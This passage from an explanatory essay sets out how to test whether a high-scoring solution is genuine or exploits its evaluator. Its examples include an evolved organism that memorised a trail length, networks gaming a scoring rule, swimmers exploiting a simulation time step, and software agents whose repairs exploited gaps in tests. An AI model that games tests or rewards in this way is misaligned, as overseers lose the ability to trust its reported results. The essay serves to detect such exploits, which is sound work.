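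If the task was to collect as much food as possible on the trails provided, the organism solved it perfectly. If the task was to follow trails in general, it had memorized a length. Lehman and colleagues list the organism among unexpected but valid solutions. They list the networks that simply alternated between eating and not eating as a case of badly specified scoring, although those networks also relied on a regularity that the experimenters had created by accident. One difference is that the networks ignored nearly everything they sensed, whereas the organism read the cues and followed the trail. It would be hard to draw that distinction from the score each retained when the test changed.

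The retained score might not even show the organism's failure. On the lengthened trail, the organism visits about as many cells as before, so if it still copies itself, it should earn about the same bonus and R should be close to 1. But an organism that followed the cues would double its bonus with every added cell, so with ten more cells it would earn about a thousand times as much as before. The failure is visible only when the organism's score on the longer trail is compared with the score that following the cues would earn there.

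Babak Hodjat's program for a multiplexer problem, a task that involves forwarding a selected signal, was suspiciously small. DEAP's *Multiplexer 3-8 Problem*, part of the manual for a software library, describes a version in which three address bits select one of eight data bits. Those 11 bits have 2¹¹, or 2,048, possible combinations, each of which is an input. Hodjat's program passed on every possible input, which no incorrect program can do, so that result outweighed any suspicion about its size.

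Testing only a sample of the inputs would have been a much weaker check. A program that gets one of 2,048 inputs wrong has a 95 per cent chance of passing 100 different tests chosen at random. But testing every input soon becomes impossible as multiplexers get larger, since one with six address bits has 64 data bits and more than 10²¹ possible inputs.

A program that relies on the order in which a logic engine evaluates rules would probably fail if someone changed that order. If the order is a documented feature of the engine, the program may rely on it, just as an ordinary program may rely on its instructions running from top to bottom. If the program has to run on other engines, it needs to be rewritten, but the failure would not cast doubt on its earlier correct answers.

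### Testing a suspicious result

An engineer can interpret a collapse more reliably by working out, before running any test, which changes a genuine solution should survive and why. The reason might be a proof, a law of physics or a stated requirement, such as the range of floors on which a robot must walk. Writing down the expected score also helps, because some changes should raise it. If nobody can explain why a genuine solution should survive a change, a collapse under that change is weak evidence of cheating.

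The next step is to change one thing at a time. Grabowski and colleagues did this when they added cells to the end of a familiar trail without moving any turns. The organism turned early, which showed that it was relying on distance. An entirely new right-turn trail was less informative. The organism walked all of it and seemed to succeed, but it was stuck in its counting loop and failed to copy itself. Changing several things together can still be useful afterwards, since some candidates fail only when two conditions change at once.

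Each change should also be tried at several sizes and, where possible, in both directions. The size at which a score collapses can be better evidence than the collapse itself. In the calculation for Sims's twitching swimmers, for example, drag cancelled the free energy once the time step fell below 0.0075 seconds. If an engineer predicted that value and the swimmer's speed then dropped at about that point, the match would be hard to explain by ordinary fragility. But a predicted threshold doesn't prove that the evaluator is flawed, because Doyle's controller also fails at a size that theory predicts, and nothing is wrong with its evaluator.

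A known genuine solution should then go through the same tests as a control. Suppose a suspicious gait keeps 20 per cent of its score on a softer floor. If a gait that engineers designed by hand keeps 25 per cent, the floor is hard to walk on. If the hand-designed gait keeps 95 per cent, the suspicious gait is more likely to be an exploit. The two should have similar scores at the start, because a control that scores badly may have little room to fall. For example, a Pong player that loses 21–0 will keep that score under any disturbance.

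Testing one genuine solution as a control is better than testing none, but it doesn't establish how often genuine solutions collapse. Even if ten genuine solutions all survive, the true rate of collapse among them could be as high as 26 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. If 80 per cent of exploits collapse, the likelihood ratio might then be only about 3. Running a known exploit is also useful. If it survives, the test can't detect that kind of flaw, and a pass by the suspicious candidate is only weak evidence that it is genuine.

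Suitable controls are hard to find when a candidate scores far above anything known. The engineer can then use weaker solutions and allow for the difference, or compare nearly identical candidates. Reflection similarly looks for identical or very similar repairs that received different grades when it trains software agents. Such a discrepancy suggests a problem with the grading rather than the repairs.

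The engineer should find out what caused the collapse before deciding what to call the candidate. Grabowski and colleagues replaced the 16 instructions in the organism's counting routine, one at a time, with an instruction that did nothing, and ran each altered organism on both kinds of trail. The results needed careful interpretation. On right-turn trails, the organism still copied itself without the instruction that adds one to the count, so that instruction was classed as unnecessary. But without it, the organism missed the second turn, wandered off the trail and earned a much smaller bonus.

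The cause may be a flaw in the original evaluator, a real sensitivity in the solution, or a mistake in the new test. Reflection's model judges check for a flawed evaluator by examining whether successful repairs exploited gaps in the tests, and for a mistaken test by examining whether the hidden tests required something the task gave no reason to assume. If the cause remains unknown, the engineer can still report the odds and the rates used to calculate them.

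Candidates that pass also need some attention, especially if their scores stay flat where the work should have become harder. In the invented example, 10 of the 865 passes are exploits, so an engineer inspecting passes at random would have to look at about 87 to find one.
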